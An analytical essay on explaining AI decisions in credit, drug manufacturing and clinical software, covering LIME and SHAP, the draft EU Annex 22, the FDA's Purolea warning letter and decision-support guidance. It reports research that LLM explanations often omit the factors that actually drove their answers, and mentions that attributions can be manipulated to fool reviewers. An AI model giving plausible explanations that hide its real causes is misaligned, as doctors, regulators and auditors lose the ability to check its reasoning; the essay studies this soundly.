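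Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into numerical measures and compared six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on four datasets. One was German Credit, a public set of loan records that researchers often use. The methods often disagreed, even about which features mattered most. In a further study, data scientists saw pairs of conflicting explanations and said which they would rely on. They tended to use rules of thumb, such as preferring the method whose theory they found more convincing. Another was to choose the explanation that better matched their intuition, which favors plausible explanations.

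LIME and SHAP can disagree about the same applicant and both be accurate, because LIME describes how the output varies around the applicant, while SHAP divides the difference between the applicant's output and a reference among the input features. But a lender has to turn one of these results into a list of principal reasons, and Regulation B does not specify which method to use. A lender could try several and send the least awkward reasons. A model's owner can also manipulate the attributions, as Slack and colleagues showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020).

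### What an attribution cannot reveal

A refused applicant may care less about shares than about what to change. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) examined whether attributions can answer that kind of question in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (PNAS). Their main theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. In a complete method, the shares add up to the difference between the model's output for this case and its output for the reference. In a linear method, the attributions for a model that is a sum of separate parts are the sums of the parts' attributions. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, one of the heat-map methods tested on X-rays.

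The theorem also assumes that the model could be any member of a fairly rich family of functions, a condition that neural networks easily meet. Under these assumptions, using the attributions to infer how the model behaves near a given case is, in the worst case, no better than random guessing.

Suppose a model's approval chance depends only on income, and is 0.45 for the reference person and 0.05 for the applicant. Completeness requires the attributions to add up to the difference between these chances, so income receives −0.40, whatever the model does between the two incomes. In one such model, a small pay rise would improve the applicant's chance. In another, the chance dips just above the applicant's income, perhaps because the training data held few people there, and the same pay rise would lower it. Both models give −0.40, so the applicant can't tell from the attribution whether the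 pay rise would help. Linearity extends the argument to models with many inputs.

The result is less damaging than its title suggests because it concerns the worst case, and a particular lender's model may have much less of a problem. Some lenders force their models to be monotonic, so that a higher income can never lower the score, which rules out the dip in the example. Even where the theorem applies, SHAP's shares still divide the difference from the reference as the formula prescribes. LIME falls outside the theorem because its coefficients need not add up to that difference, but this does not make LIME reliable.

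Bilodeau and colleagues also point out that anyone with access to the model can often answer such questions by running it again. For example, a lender can enter a higher income to see whether the model would have approved the application. The Court of Justice suggested essentially this for CK. The method takes a lot of computation when many inputs may change together, but little when only one or two do. The answer is necessarily true of the model because it comes from the model's own output.

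Rerunning the model does not settle which reason is principal, though. In the earlier example, A's payment record would have raised the applicant's chance to 0.40, and B's income would have raised it to 0.25. If the lender approves everyone above 0.20, either change would have been enough for approval. An American lender would still have to decide which reason to list first.

### Rudin's alternative

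Rudin would avoid most of this by not using a model that needs LIME or SHAP. She argues that an explanation must differ somewhere from the black box it explains, which applies to any field, but credit is one of the best places to test her claim that black boxes are unnecessary. In the 2019 journal version of her paper, she rejects the common belief that a more accurate model must be harder to read. She reports that for tables with meaningful columns, complex and simple methods often perform about equally well once the data is properly prepared. Her theoretical argument is that if many different models fit a dataset almost equally well, there is a good chance that at least one is simple.

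Rudin's evidence from credit comes from a 2018 competition organised by FICO, the company behind the most widely used American credit score, with several universities and Google. Entrants received data on thousands of applicants for home equity credit lines and were asked to build a black box and explain it. Rudin and Radin recount in *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI When We Don't Need To?* (2019) that Rudin's team found it did not need a black box. The team submitted a model that groups related inputs into small scores, each readable on its own, and combines these into a final risk estimate. This model was nearly as accurate as the best black boxes the team had trained.

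This is good evidence against assuming that credit scoring needs an opaque model, but it comes from one dataset, and the team that built the readable model made the comparison. Experts had also already designed the dataset's columns to summarize people's credit histories, so much of the difficult work was done before the competition. A lender with millions of customers might care about a difference in accuracy too small to show up in a sample of thousands. Even so, it seems reasonable to expect a lender to try a readable model first and measure any loss of accuracy.

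A readable model would still have the problem of the reference person. In a points score, the number of points an applicant "lost" on income depends on whose income the lender compares it with, which is why the commentary on Regulation B specifies comparison groups even for scorecards. But a readable model would remove the doubt about whether the explanation describes the model. An applicant who disputes a reason can look at the formula that produced the score. Leonelli observes that an applicant who challenges a LIME or SHAP explanation is instead challenging an approximation built by a separate procedure.

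The main reply to Rudin is that some tasks have no accurate simple model. Nobody knows how to write a short list of rules that reads letters, recognises speech or interprets photographs as well as a large neural network does. Rudin's 2019 paper describes image classifiers that compare parts of a picture with parts of training pictures, which suggests that interpretable models can handle more than tabular data. These classifiers still use a neural network to judge the resemblance, and they choose from a list of labels. Nothing comparable exists for a language model that writes open-ended text.

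For credit, the reply is persuasive mainly when the application contains more than a table. Suppose a self-employed applicant sends bank statements and a letter explaining a bad year. A points score can't use these documents, but a language model could extract the income and the number of missed payments and pass them to a readable model that makes the decision. Leonelli's proposed design divides the work in a similar way. Nobody could explain how the language model extracted an income of €1,900 a month, but the applicant could check the figure against their own statements and correct it. Information that fits none of the columns, such as the reason for the bad year, is harder to handle. The lender must either ignore it or have the language model judge it, and the second option makes part of the decision opaque again.

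### What bank supervisors expect

Bank supervisors have their own interest in how credit models work, because a faulty model can cost a bank money as well as treat applicants unfairly. On April 17, 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced the model risk guidance that had been in place since 2011. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), which the Federal Reserve issued as SR 26-2, covers the development, validation, monitoring and governance of models. It also rescinded the OCC's 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models.

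The new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI (systems that take actions as well as produce output) because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Its definition of a model covers a neural network that scores loan applications, but the guidance does not apply to a language model that assesses the same applications. The agencies expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticize a bank for departing from it.

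The agencies said they would soon issue a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. Such a request collects comments and imposes no rules. On July 9, the consultancy CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described the request as planned. FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* reports a separate FDIC request, which concerns examinations of banks' information technology and does not replace the agencies' request. Meanwhile, examiners from the OCC and the Federal Reserve had begun asking banks to map their use of AI in lending and other higher-risk areas, according to unnamed sources in CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*.

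On November 4, the OCC partly filled the gap on its own by announcing a framework for its examiners in *Super Intelligence* (2026). Following an executive order, federal agencies now use "super intelligence" for what they used to call artificial intelligence, according to Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026). The framework is mainly for generative and agentic systems, and the uses it covers include credit decisions. It creates no new requirements for banks, according to the National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*.

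The framework gives examiners an illustrative four-tier scheme for sorting uses by risk. Legal 500 reports that it places real-time credit decisions in the highest tier and AI-assisted underwriting in the next. One scoring factor is whether someone can trace an output to a rationale that satisfies legal duties, such as the duty to give notice of a refusal. Under Regulation B, that rationale must give the actual reasons. A language model can list plausible reasons, such as low income and missed payments, when something else in the application caused the refusal, so an examiner would need evidence beyond the list.

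## The draft European rule on AI in medicine manufacturing

European medicine regulators have proposed keeping generative AI out of the manufacturing decisions that matter most to patients. This goes further than American bank supervisors, who left it out of their model guidance because it is new and changes quickly. The European proposal is a draft annex to the EU guide to good manufacturing practice (GMP), the rules drug makers follow so that every batch is safe and meets its specification. Inspectors at the European Medicines Agency (EMA) wrote it with the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), whose members include regulators outside the EU, and published it for comment in July 2025. Companies that export to the EU have to meet EU GMP wherever they operate, as Drapeau (2026) notes in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, a trade journal commentary.

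PIC/S's *Annex 22* covers critical applications, meaning those with a direct impact on patient safety, product quality or data integrity. Examples would be a camera system that rejects cracked vials, or a program that reads a batch record (the log of every step and measurement in making a batch) to help decide whether the batch can go on sale.

### Static and deterministic models only

The draft applies to models that learned from data, provided that they do not keep learning while in use (static) and give identical outputs for identical inputs (deterministic). The draft therefore states that generative AI and large language models "should not be used in critical GMP applications". Manufacturers may still use them for non-critical work if qualified staff take responsibility for checking that the outputs are suitable.

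Most language models are static in this sense, because the vendor fixes the weights before release and changes them only with a new version. The main reason for excluding them is therefore that their outputs vary.

That variation comes from the random draw of each token. A setting called temperature, T, controls how random the draw is. The software divides each token's score z by T before it applies softmax:

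p(token k) = exp(z_k / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Suppose there are only two possible tokens, "minor" with a score of 2 and "major" with a score of 1. At T = 1, "minor" has a 73% chance of being chosen. Its chance rises to 88% at T = 0.5 and to more than 99.99% at T = 0.1. The formula breaks down at T = 0, so the software always takes the token with the highest score. Alternatively, an engineer can keep the random draw but fix its starting number, so that the program produces the same "random" numbers on every run.

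Even at temperature zero, a model can give different answers to the same prompt. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, adding 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right gives 100, because each 0.4 is rounded away. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and adding 100 then gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. A language model sums thousands of products to compute the score of each possible next token, and the order can depend on the hardware, the software version and how many other requests the server is handling. The resulting differences are tiny, but when two tokens have almost the same score, they can change which one the model picks. Every later token depends on that choice, so the rest of the answer may change too.

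Engineers can remove these causes too, by keeping the hardware and software unchanged and using routines that add numbers in the same order regardless of load, though this usually slows the model. A manufacturer could therefore run a language model that returns identical outputs for identical inputs. The draft would still exclude it by name, even though the reason for the exclusion would no longer apply.

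### Repeatable but still opaque

Repeatability lets an investigator reproduce a faulty answer months later, and a tester run each test case once instead of many times. It also lets someone who edits a prompt be sure that the edit caused any change in the answer. But a quality manager who sees the same verdict on the same batch record ten times knows no more about the reason for it than after the first. Chest X-ray classifiers are normally repeatable too, and doctors still can't tell what drives their scores.

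Repeatability also gives only limited protection against errors, because it concerns identical inputs and a plant almost never produces the same batch record twice. It is more important that the model treat similar records alike. A deterministic model might consistently call a deviation (a departure from the approved procedure or limits) minor when the operator writes "probe replaced" and major when the operator writes "replaced probe".

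Conversely, people can understand a process well even though its results vary. Drapeau gives the example of biological tests of a drug's potency, whose results naturally vary. Drug makers already validate these tests by measuring the variation, setting limits and monitoring the results. Drapeau argues that the real difficulty with language models is a combination of problems: their outputs vary, manufacturers may be unable to inspect the training data, nobody can fully reconstruct why an output occurred, and the vendor may change the model. These would be better grounds for an exclusion than variation alone, although some of them would also count against deterministic neural networks, which the draft allows.

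### Explanations for the permitted models

Section 8 of the draft sets out what manufacturers must explain about the models they may use. During testing, the system should record which features in the test data contributed to each decision, using SHAP, LIME or heat maps "where applicable". Someone must then review those features before approving the test results, to make sure the model relies on relevant ones.

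This is a fairly sensible use of attribution. The reviewer looks at many explanations before the model goes into service, much as investigators did when they found shortcuts in COVID-19 detectors. Suppose a vial inspection model was trained on photographs of cracked vials from one production line and intact vials from another. If its heat maps kept highlighting the conveyor belt, the reviewer would have good reason to stop the approval.

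Section 8 doesn't require anyone to check whether the explanations are faithful to the model. A heat-map method that traces edges regardless of what the network has learned would outline both the vial and the crack, and would probably satisfy the reviewer. The section also doesn't cover the choice of reference cases for SHAP or of neighbourhood for LIME, either of which can change which feature ranks highest. A careful manufacturer could test the explanation method, for instance by training a copy of the model on images with a small mark beside every crack and checking whether the heat maps highlight the mark.

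### A language model that reviews a batch record

Suppose a manufacturer wants to use a language model, through a vendor's online service, to review batch records. In one record, the dryer reached 64 °C for 12 minutes, above the 60 °C limit, and the operator noted that a faulty temperature probe had been replaced. The model writes that the deviation is minor and the batch can proceed. The draft prohibits this use, but if the final text allowed it, the other sections would presumably apply. Drapeau argues that sections 6, 8, 9 and 10 are hard to apply to a language model. The problems with sections 6 and 10 look more manageable than he suggests.

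Section 6 requires test data that played no part in developing the model. Drapeau considers this impossible to prove for a model trained on a vast collection of text that the manufacturer can't inspect. But the section allows the test data to be collected after training has finished. Manufacturers constantly produce new, confidential batch records, and can test the model on those written after the vendor fixed its weights. The vendor might train the next version on records that customers sent in, so the manufacturer would then need fresh records or a contract that forbids such training.

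Section 10 puts the model under change control, so the manufacturer must document any change, decide whether to retest, and be able to detect unauthorised changes. With a hosted model, the vendor can alter the weights, the hidden instructions that accompany each prompt or the safety filters, perhaps without the customer noticing. A manufacturer could insist on a fixed version, or download an open model, run it on its own computers and check that the files stay the same. That would largely solve the problem of unnoticed changes, but it would not make the model easier to understand.

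Under Section 9, manufacturers should log a confidence score for each prediction, where applicable, and set a threshold. If the score is very low, they should consider having the model return "undecided". A language model assigns a probability to each token, but this estimates how likely the token is to come next, not how likely the statement is to be true. A false sentence can easily score higher than a true one if it is more fluently worded. A model that puts most of its probability on one verdict may also split it among the wordings "minor", "low-risk" and "not significant", so that each gets a low probability. Length lowers the probability too. If a model gives each of 50 tokens a probability of 0.95, the probability of the whole answer is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%.

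The manufacturer could get a more useful score by making the model choose between "minor" and "major" and recording the probability of each. It could then check the calibration on records where experts have settled the answer. Roughly nine in ten verdicts with a score of about 0.9 should be right, and if they are not, a correction fitted to those records may help. This in effect turns the language model into a classifier. The score would not measure whether the model's written reasons are correct, and the manufacturer would have to repeat the check after changing the model or the prompt. Section 9 doesn't mention that ordinary classifiers need calibration too.

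### Attribution for generated text

Section 8 is the hardest to satisfy, because generated text gives SHAP and LIME neither a fixed list of inputs nor a number to explain. One way around this is to remove or alter pieces of the prompt and measure the change in the output, as Goethals and colleagues do. If s is a score for the output, such as the probability of "minor", the simplest share for piece i is

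a_i = s(whole prompt) − s(prompt without piece i)

With invented figures, the drying record might give these results:

| Prompt | Probability of "minor" | Share of the missing piece |
|---|---|---|
| Whole record | 0.80 | |
| Without the temperature reading | 0.15 | 0.65 |
| Without the note about the probe | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Without the results of earlier batches | 0.78 | 0.02 |

The verdict depended on the reading and the note, and hardly at all on earlier batches. The shares show that the note mattered, but not why. They are consistent with a quality manager's possible guess that the model attributed the high reading to the faulty probe. They add up to 1.17, more than the 0.80 they are supposed to explain, because the joint effect of the reading and the note is counted in both shares. SHAP's rule would avoid this but takes many more runs. Other methods, including LIME and the related SMILE,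 remove several pieces at a time and fit a simple formula to the results. Researchers have adapted SMILE to language models.

The shares depend on several choices, including what to put in place of a removed piece. A missing entry in a batch record is itself a deviation, so if someone deletes the temperature reading, the model may react to the gap, and the 0.15 would then reveal little about the reading. The underscores that Goethals and colleagues use as masks could look like an illegible entry. Replacing 64 °C with 58 °C avoids both problems but tests something different, which is what the model would have written if the dryer had stayed within its limit.

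The size of the pieces also affects the shares. If the maintenance log also mentions the new probe, removing either the log entry or the operator's note may change nothing, and both get a share near zero even if the verdict depended on them. Removing them together would show this, but a record with 400 entries has 79,800 possible pairs. The choice of score can also change the shares. If the software compares the full text of the answers instead of the verdicts, the earlier batches may get a large share just because the model's summary no longer mentions them when they are removed.

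Still, each rerun records what the model actually does, so this method is more trustworthy than asking the model for its reasons. But attribution by removal helps little with what may be the most dangerous error in reviewing a batch record, missing a deviation. If the model misses the high temperature and writes "no deviations found", it will probably write the same after a tester removes almost any entry, so every entry's share will be close to zero. To learn more, the tester would have to raise the reading to 75 °C or move it to another page and see when the model reports it, which is closer to performance testing than to explaining the original answer.

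### Objections and revision

The consultation closed on October 7, 2025, and drew about 1,300 comments, according to EMA's summary of a February 2026 meeting (EMA, 2026). In its *Submission of comments on Annex 22 Artificial Intelligence*, the International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering (ISPE) asked the regulators to make clear that quality risk management applies to AI. Under this approach, manufacturers match their controls to the likelihood and severity of harm. Brendan Cuddy, who chairs EMA's inspectors' group, told Cell & Gene in *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP* (2026) that the comments favoured judging a model by its use instead of its technology. The drafting group would have to decide whether the text could focus on a model's impact on patients and products instead of the distinction between deterministic and probabilistic models. That change would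 bring the text closer to the FDA's January 2025 draft guidance, which assesses a model's credibility for a defined use.

Drapeau supports the risk-based approach by comparing models with people. Operators' work varies from day to day, and GMP manages this through training, procedures and named responsibility without expecting operators to be deterministic. This is a fair argument against requiring identical outputs from models. But different people tend to make different mistakes, so a second reader often catches what the first one missed. A single model that reads every batch record can repeat the same mistake in all of them, especially if it is deterministic.

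EMA held a workshop on these questions, with an open session for experts on June 30, 2026, and a closed one for the drafting group on July 1. EMA's event page, *Good manufacturing practice*, lists the questions for the experts. Many concern guardrails, which are controls around a model that block or flag bad outputs. EMA asked how reliably guardrails catch invented data, what should happen when they fail, and whether there are critical decisions for which no combination of guardrails and human oversight is enough. EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) lists speakers from industry and professional associations to introduce all six topics.

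Explainability is not one of the workshop's six topics. The workshop's aims include transparency, and its questions mention traceability, but none of the questions is about how a manufacturer could show why a model generated a particular output. If the final annex allows language models and leaves section 8 unchanged, manufacturers will have to record the features behind each decision without an agreed way to do it.

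EMA said the workshop would produce a report, which Drapeau said in August was still to come. In February, EMA expected to publish the final annex by the end of 2026. Under their current work plan, the inspectors are to send a final text to the European Commission by then, according to ECA Academy's *New EMA GMP Guidelines in the next three Years*, and EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026) of a June meeting list publication for early 2027. The annex was still a consultation draft on November 4.

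### Human review in place of testing

Sections 3.3 and 10.5 of the draft let a manufacturer do less testing of a model that only advises a human operator. In that case, the description of the model's intended use must include the operator's responsibility. The manufacturer must also monitor the operator's training and consistency, as it would for any manual process, and keep records. For critical processes, the operator may have to review every output.

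Drapeau thinks these two clauses already contain the answer for generative AI, because no technical control can be accountable for the final decision. He proposes qualifying a person to use a specific version of a system for a specific task, by testing whether they can spot an invented reference or an altered fact under time pressure. He admits that the reviewer sees only the finished text, and that automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when one should question it, makes reviewing it harder.

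Even a very good reviewer will miss some errors. In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, the consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a client whose AI tool sorted deviations by risk, with the quality team approving each classification. A periodic review found that the tool had rated every deviation from one packaging site medium or low, though some should have been rated high. The tool had learned from a site that made sterile products, and it gave a low or medium rating when it didn't find words such as "sterile". Each rating had looked plausible, and the pattern appeared only when the reviewers compared several months of results.

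This is one consultant's account, without figures, but it shows why individual review is a poor substitute for testing. Section 3.2 of the draft suggests dividing the data into subgroups, for example by site. A test on packaging records would probably have exposed the fault without any explanation of the model. A feature review under section 8 might also have worked, since heavy reliance on the word "sterile" would have looked odd to anyone who knew where the tool would be used. Section 3.3 allows less testing when a person checks the outputs, so it relies on that person to catch errors that testing is better at finding.

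### The warning letter to Purolea

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has already acted against a manufacturer that relied on AI without reviewing its output. Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a small Michigan company, made homeopathic drugs, including products for shingles and genital herpes. According to the FDA's April 2 warning letter, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), inspectors found insects and filth in the facility in October 2025 and learned that the company had released products without testing them for microbes.

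The company told the inspectors that it had used AI agents to write its drug specifications, procedures and master production records. It had also distributed drugs without first validating the process that made them. When the inspectors pointed this out, the company replied that it hadn't known validation was required because its AI agent had never mentioned it.

The FDA treated the failure to review the AI-generated documents as a violation of the rule that makes a firm's quality unit responsible for its procedures and specifications. Purolea had already stopped production. If it resumes production with the help of AI, an authorised member of its quality unit must review and clear any output or recommendation from an AI agent. Manufacturing Chemist's *Pharma 5.0* describes the letter as probably the first enforcement action to name AI misuse as a manufacturing deficiency. It was the fourth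 FDA warning letter to mention AI, according to NutraIngredients' *FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse of AI* (2026).

In its letter, the FDA did not ask why the agent had left out process validation, and the answer would not have changed the violation. The company was responsible for knowing the rules, and a competent person could have found the omission by comparing the documents with the regulations. An AI system's opacity matters less when a reviewer can check its output directly against another source.

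It is less clear how thorough the review has to be. According to National Law Review's *FDA Warns Against "Over-Reliance" on AI Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2026), Michael Davis, the acting director of the FDA's drug centre, said that an expert from the quality unit must clear any AI output before the company acts on it. The article suggests that companies could review less as evidence for a tool's reliability grows, but the FDA has not said whether it would accept this. Until it does, quality staff who may be held responsible have little reason to review less. For the drying verdict, a full review would mean reading the batch record again, which is the work the model was supposed to save.

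## Language models that advise doctors

American law relies on human review for some of the software that advises doctors. Under section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in 2016, such software is not a medical device if it meets four criteria. The FDA's device rules, including clearance or approval before sale where a device needs it, then don't apply. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document, sets out the criteria:

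1. The software does not analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns such as heart tracings.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It is meant to let that professional "independently review the basis" of the recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on them when deciding about a patient.

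Chest X-ray classifiers fail the first criterion. A language model that reads typed notes and laboratory results can meet the first three, so its legal status may depend on the fourth.

### How the FDA reads the fourth criterion

The FDA's current guidance dates from January 29, 2026, and makes a small correction to the January 6 version, which had replaced one from 2022. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that critics of the 2022 version argued it imposed conditions with no basis in the statute. The FDA issued the January 6 version without asking for public comment. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) calls this unusual for changes of this size.

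The guidance is not binding, and developers may meet the criterion in other ways. The FDA recommends that they tell the doctor:

- what the software is for, and which users and patients it is meant for
- which medical information it needs, how to obtain it and how good it has to be
- how the algorithm works in general, what data it relies on and how it performed in clinical studies, all in plain language
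- what is known and unknown about the individual patient, such as missing or unexpected values.

Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions can't meet the fourth criterion, because the doctor is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its advice. A sepsis alarm therefore remains a device, however good its explanations are. The FDA adds that urgency increases automation bias, which can lead a doctor to follow wrong advice or miss something the software didn't flag.

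The guidance mentions "AI/ML techniques" once, as one of several ways to produce recommendations, and never mentions generative AI. The developer of a language model could supply most of the items on the list. But the FDA also says that doctors benefit from understanding how the software's logic applied to the particular patient, and nobody can reliably explain that for a language model.

Two of the FDA's examples suggest that the basis for a recommendation can mean either the medical evidence or what drove the software's output. Software that ranks treatments for depression fails the fourth criterion because it doesn't provide the full reports of the studies it relies on or identify those that best match the patient. Software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram fails partly because the doctor can't see the "key variables that influenced the recommendations".

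### A sound reason that was not the cause

The evidential basis of a piece of advice is the medical evidence for it, which a doctor can check without knowing anything about the model. The causal basis is whatever made the model produce the advice. The two can differ in a language model, but they are the same in a program that applies a guideline step by step, because the program computes its output from the guideline's rules.

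A hypothetical 70-year-old man has atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that can cause strokes. Doctors estimate his stroke risk with a points score, and guidelines recommend a blood thinner for men with at least two points. He has three, one each for his age, high blood pressure and diabetes. His record also contains a line from an earlier visit, "Plan: start apixaban" (a blood thinner). The model recommends apixaban and cites the guideline and his three points. The doctor checks both and finds them correct.

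Suppose the developer then reruns the model on altered records:

| Version of the record | Points | Model's advice |
|---|---|---|
| As written | 3 | Apixaban |
| Without the line about the plan | 3 | No blood thinner |
| With the line, but aged 55 and without high blood pressure or diabetes | 0 | Apixaban |

The advice depends on the earlier doctor's plan, not on the risk score. This does no harm to the real patient, for whom the evidence supports the advice, but it would expose the patient in the last row to a risk of bleeding with little benefit. A doctor who treats the model as an independent second opinion is also counting the earlier doctor's opinion twice.

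Asking the model why it recommended apixaban would not necessarily reveal this. The model writes the explanation like any other text, with its advice now part of the prompt. If x is the record, y the advice and e the explanation, the model draws e from P(e | x, y). The explanation is written after the advice, so it cannot have contributed to the advice. If the model had a 70% chance of recommending apixaban and a 30% chance of recommending nothing, the random draw determined which answer it would justify, and it could probably have written a plausible justification for either.

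### Whether references support the advice

Many medical tools now supply references through retrieval-augmented generation. The software divides a library of texts into passages, finds those closest in meaning to the question, and adds them to the prompt. The model can then write an answer that cites them.

*When fluency outpaces provenance* separates three questions about a citation: whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the user's situation. The answer to the first is now often yes. In *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026) put 150 standard prompts to OpenEvidence, a retrieval-based tool for clinicians, and examined all 4,979 references it returned. They confirmed none as fabricated and found attribution errors in three abstracts. They did not test whether the references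 supported the tool's claims.

SourceCheckup, a 2025 evaluation in *Nature Communications*, compared the medical statements in language models' answers with the sources that the models cited. According to *When fluency outpaces provenance*, working links did not ensure that the sources fully supported the answer, even when the model used retrieval. For a busy doctor, this error is more dangerous than a citation to a nonexistent paper, because finding it requires reading the source and not just clicking the link.

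The third question needs medical judgement. A trial showing that apixaban prevents strokes may still be a poor guide for a patient with failing kidneys if it excluded such patients.

*Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* proposes splitting a long answer into single claims and checking each against the sources, so that software can correct or trace each claim. This could save doctors much of the work of checking whether sources support an answer. The method would not have exposed the problem with the apixaban advice, because every claim in that answer was true.

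### Whether explanations name the cause

Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, tested whether the facts that models cite are the facts that influence their answers. They used 30 questions from MedQA, a set of medical licensing exam questions, each of which describes a patient and offers several answers. Their method works as follows:

1. A second language model lists the concepts in the question, such as the patient's vital signs or refusal of treatment.
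2. For each concept, it rewrites the question so that the reader can't determine that piece of information, and keeps the rest the same.
3. The model under test answers the original and each rewritten question 50 times, with reasoning.
4. A statistical model estimates how much each removal shifted the answers, borrowing strength from similar concepts in other questions.
5. The second language model counts how often the explanations present each concept as an influence.

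If p(y) is the probability of answer y to the original question and p′(y) its probability after the removal, the effect of the concept is

effect = Σ_y p′(y) × log[p′(y) / p(y)]

A concept's effect is zero if removing it doesn't change the model's answers, and grows the more the answers change. Faithfulness is the correlation, across the concepts in a question, between each concept's effect and how often the explanations cite it. It is 1 if the explanations cite concepts in exact proportion to their effects, and negative if they tend to cite less influential concepts more often.

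GPT-3.5 scored 0.50, GPT-4o 0.34 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.30. The uncertainty is large (for GPT-4o, the 90% interval runs from 0.05 to 0.65), so the scores don't show which model is best. They suggest that the explanations included some information about the causes but left much of it out.

One question describes a 19-year-old woman who collapsed at cheerleading practice. She has low blood pressure and a slow pulse, insists that she is fat, and refuses fluids and meals. The model has to choose her long-term treatment. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Matton and colleagues found:

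| Concept | Effect on the answer | Share of explanations citing it |
|---|---|---|
| Mental status on arrival | 0.32 | 0% |
| Vital signs on arrival | 0.07 | 100% |
| Refusal of further treatment | 0.10 | 96% |

These explanations never mention the concept with the largest effect. A doctor would probably still find them sensible, because they cite vital signs and refusal of treatment, which matter in a patient with an eating disorder.

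The newest clinical study reports a more striking result, but its evidence is weaker. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) gave 150 MedQA questions to six models, most of which anyone can download. Each model listed five clinical concepts as the basis for its answer. The researchers then removed the concepts from the question one at a time and asked again. The answer changed for only 23.3% of the concepts, and the researchers treat the rest as concepts that the model cited but did not use.

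That conclusion doesn't follow when pieces of evidence overlap, as with the two mentions of the new probe in the batch record. The man with atrial fibrillation has three points and needs two, so a program that applied the guideline and cited all three factors would score zero on this test even though its explanation was correct.

Overlap could also account for the study's finding that concepts cited for correct answers mattered less often (21.2%) than those cited for wrong ones (39.8%), because easy cases tend to contain several clues that support the same answer. The test may also count chance variation between runs as influence, and models are probably less consistent on questions they get wrong. In a worked example about a newborn, two of the five "concepts" were DiGeorge syndrome and hypoparathyroidism. Neither appears in the case as Bolla and colleagues summarise it, so it is unclear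 what the researchers removed.

Matton and colleagues avoid most chance changes in the answers by collecting 50 answers to each question. They change one concept at a time and acknowledge that their method can fail when concepts are correlated. But overlap between concepts can only hide an influence, so it can't explain why Claude's explanations left out a concept that did shift the answer. The omissions are therefore better evidence of unfaithfulness than the concepts that seemed unused.

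The wording of a question can also change a model's answer. When Bolla and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to rephrase the questions, the share of answers that stayed the same ranged from 49% for the least stable model to 90% for the most stable. Some rewrites may have altered the medical content by mistake. Still, doctors would not expect to read in an explanation that a differently worded referral letter would have led to another diagnosis.

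There is also evidence that models' explanations are informative about their behaviour, though it is not specifically from medicine. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether a model's explanation helps another model predict how the first will answer related questions. Explanations helped for every model in the main comparison, raising the predictors' accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. Even for the best models, however, they corrected only about a third of the wrong predictions.

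*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) questions whether existing tests can settle the matter, because removing a comma can unexpectedly change a model's output and repeated runs can produce different explanations. This variability is a good reason to repeat each test many times, as Matton and colleagues did. But doctors normally see one answer from one run, so it is not clear why the variability should reassure them.

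Developers might also train models to give better explanations. The method in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) inserts something into the input and checks whether the model's decision changes. It then rewards the model for mentioning the insertion if and only if the decision changed. In the case of the man with atrial fibrillation, the method would reward the model for citing the earlier plan. But the model might still not report influences that nobody thought to insert during training.

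### Whether doctors catch wrong advice

The fourth criterion rests on the assumption that a doctor who can review the basis for advice will notice when the advice is wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that tested this in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o alongside conventional resources. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice for three of the cases.

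| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Correct leading diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These figures are averages over all six cases, but in three of them every doctor received sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those three, the loss on the other three was about twice the average, or 28 points on the reasoning score. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice is worse than none.

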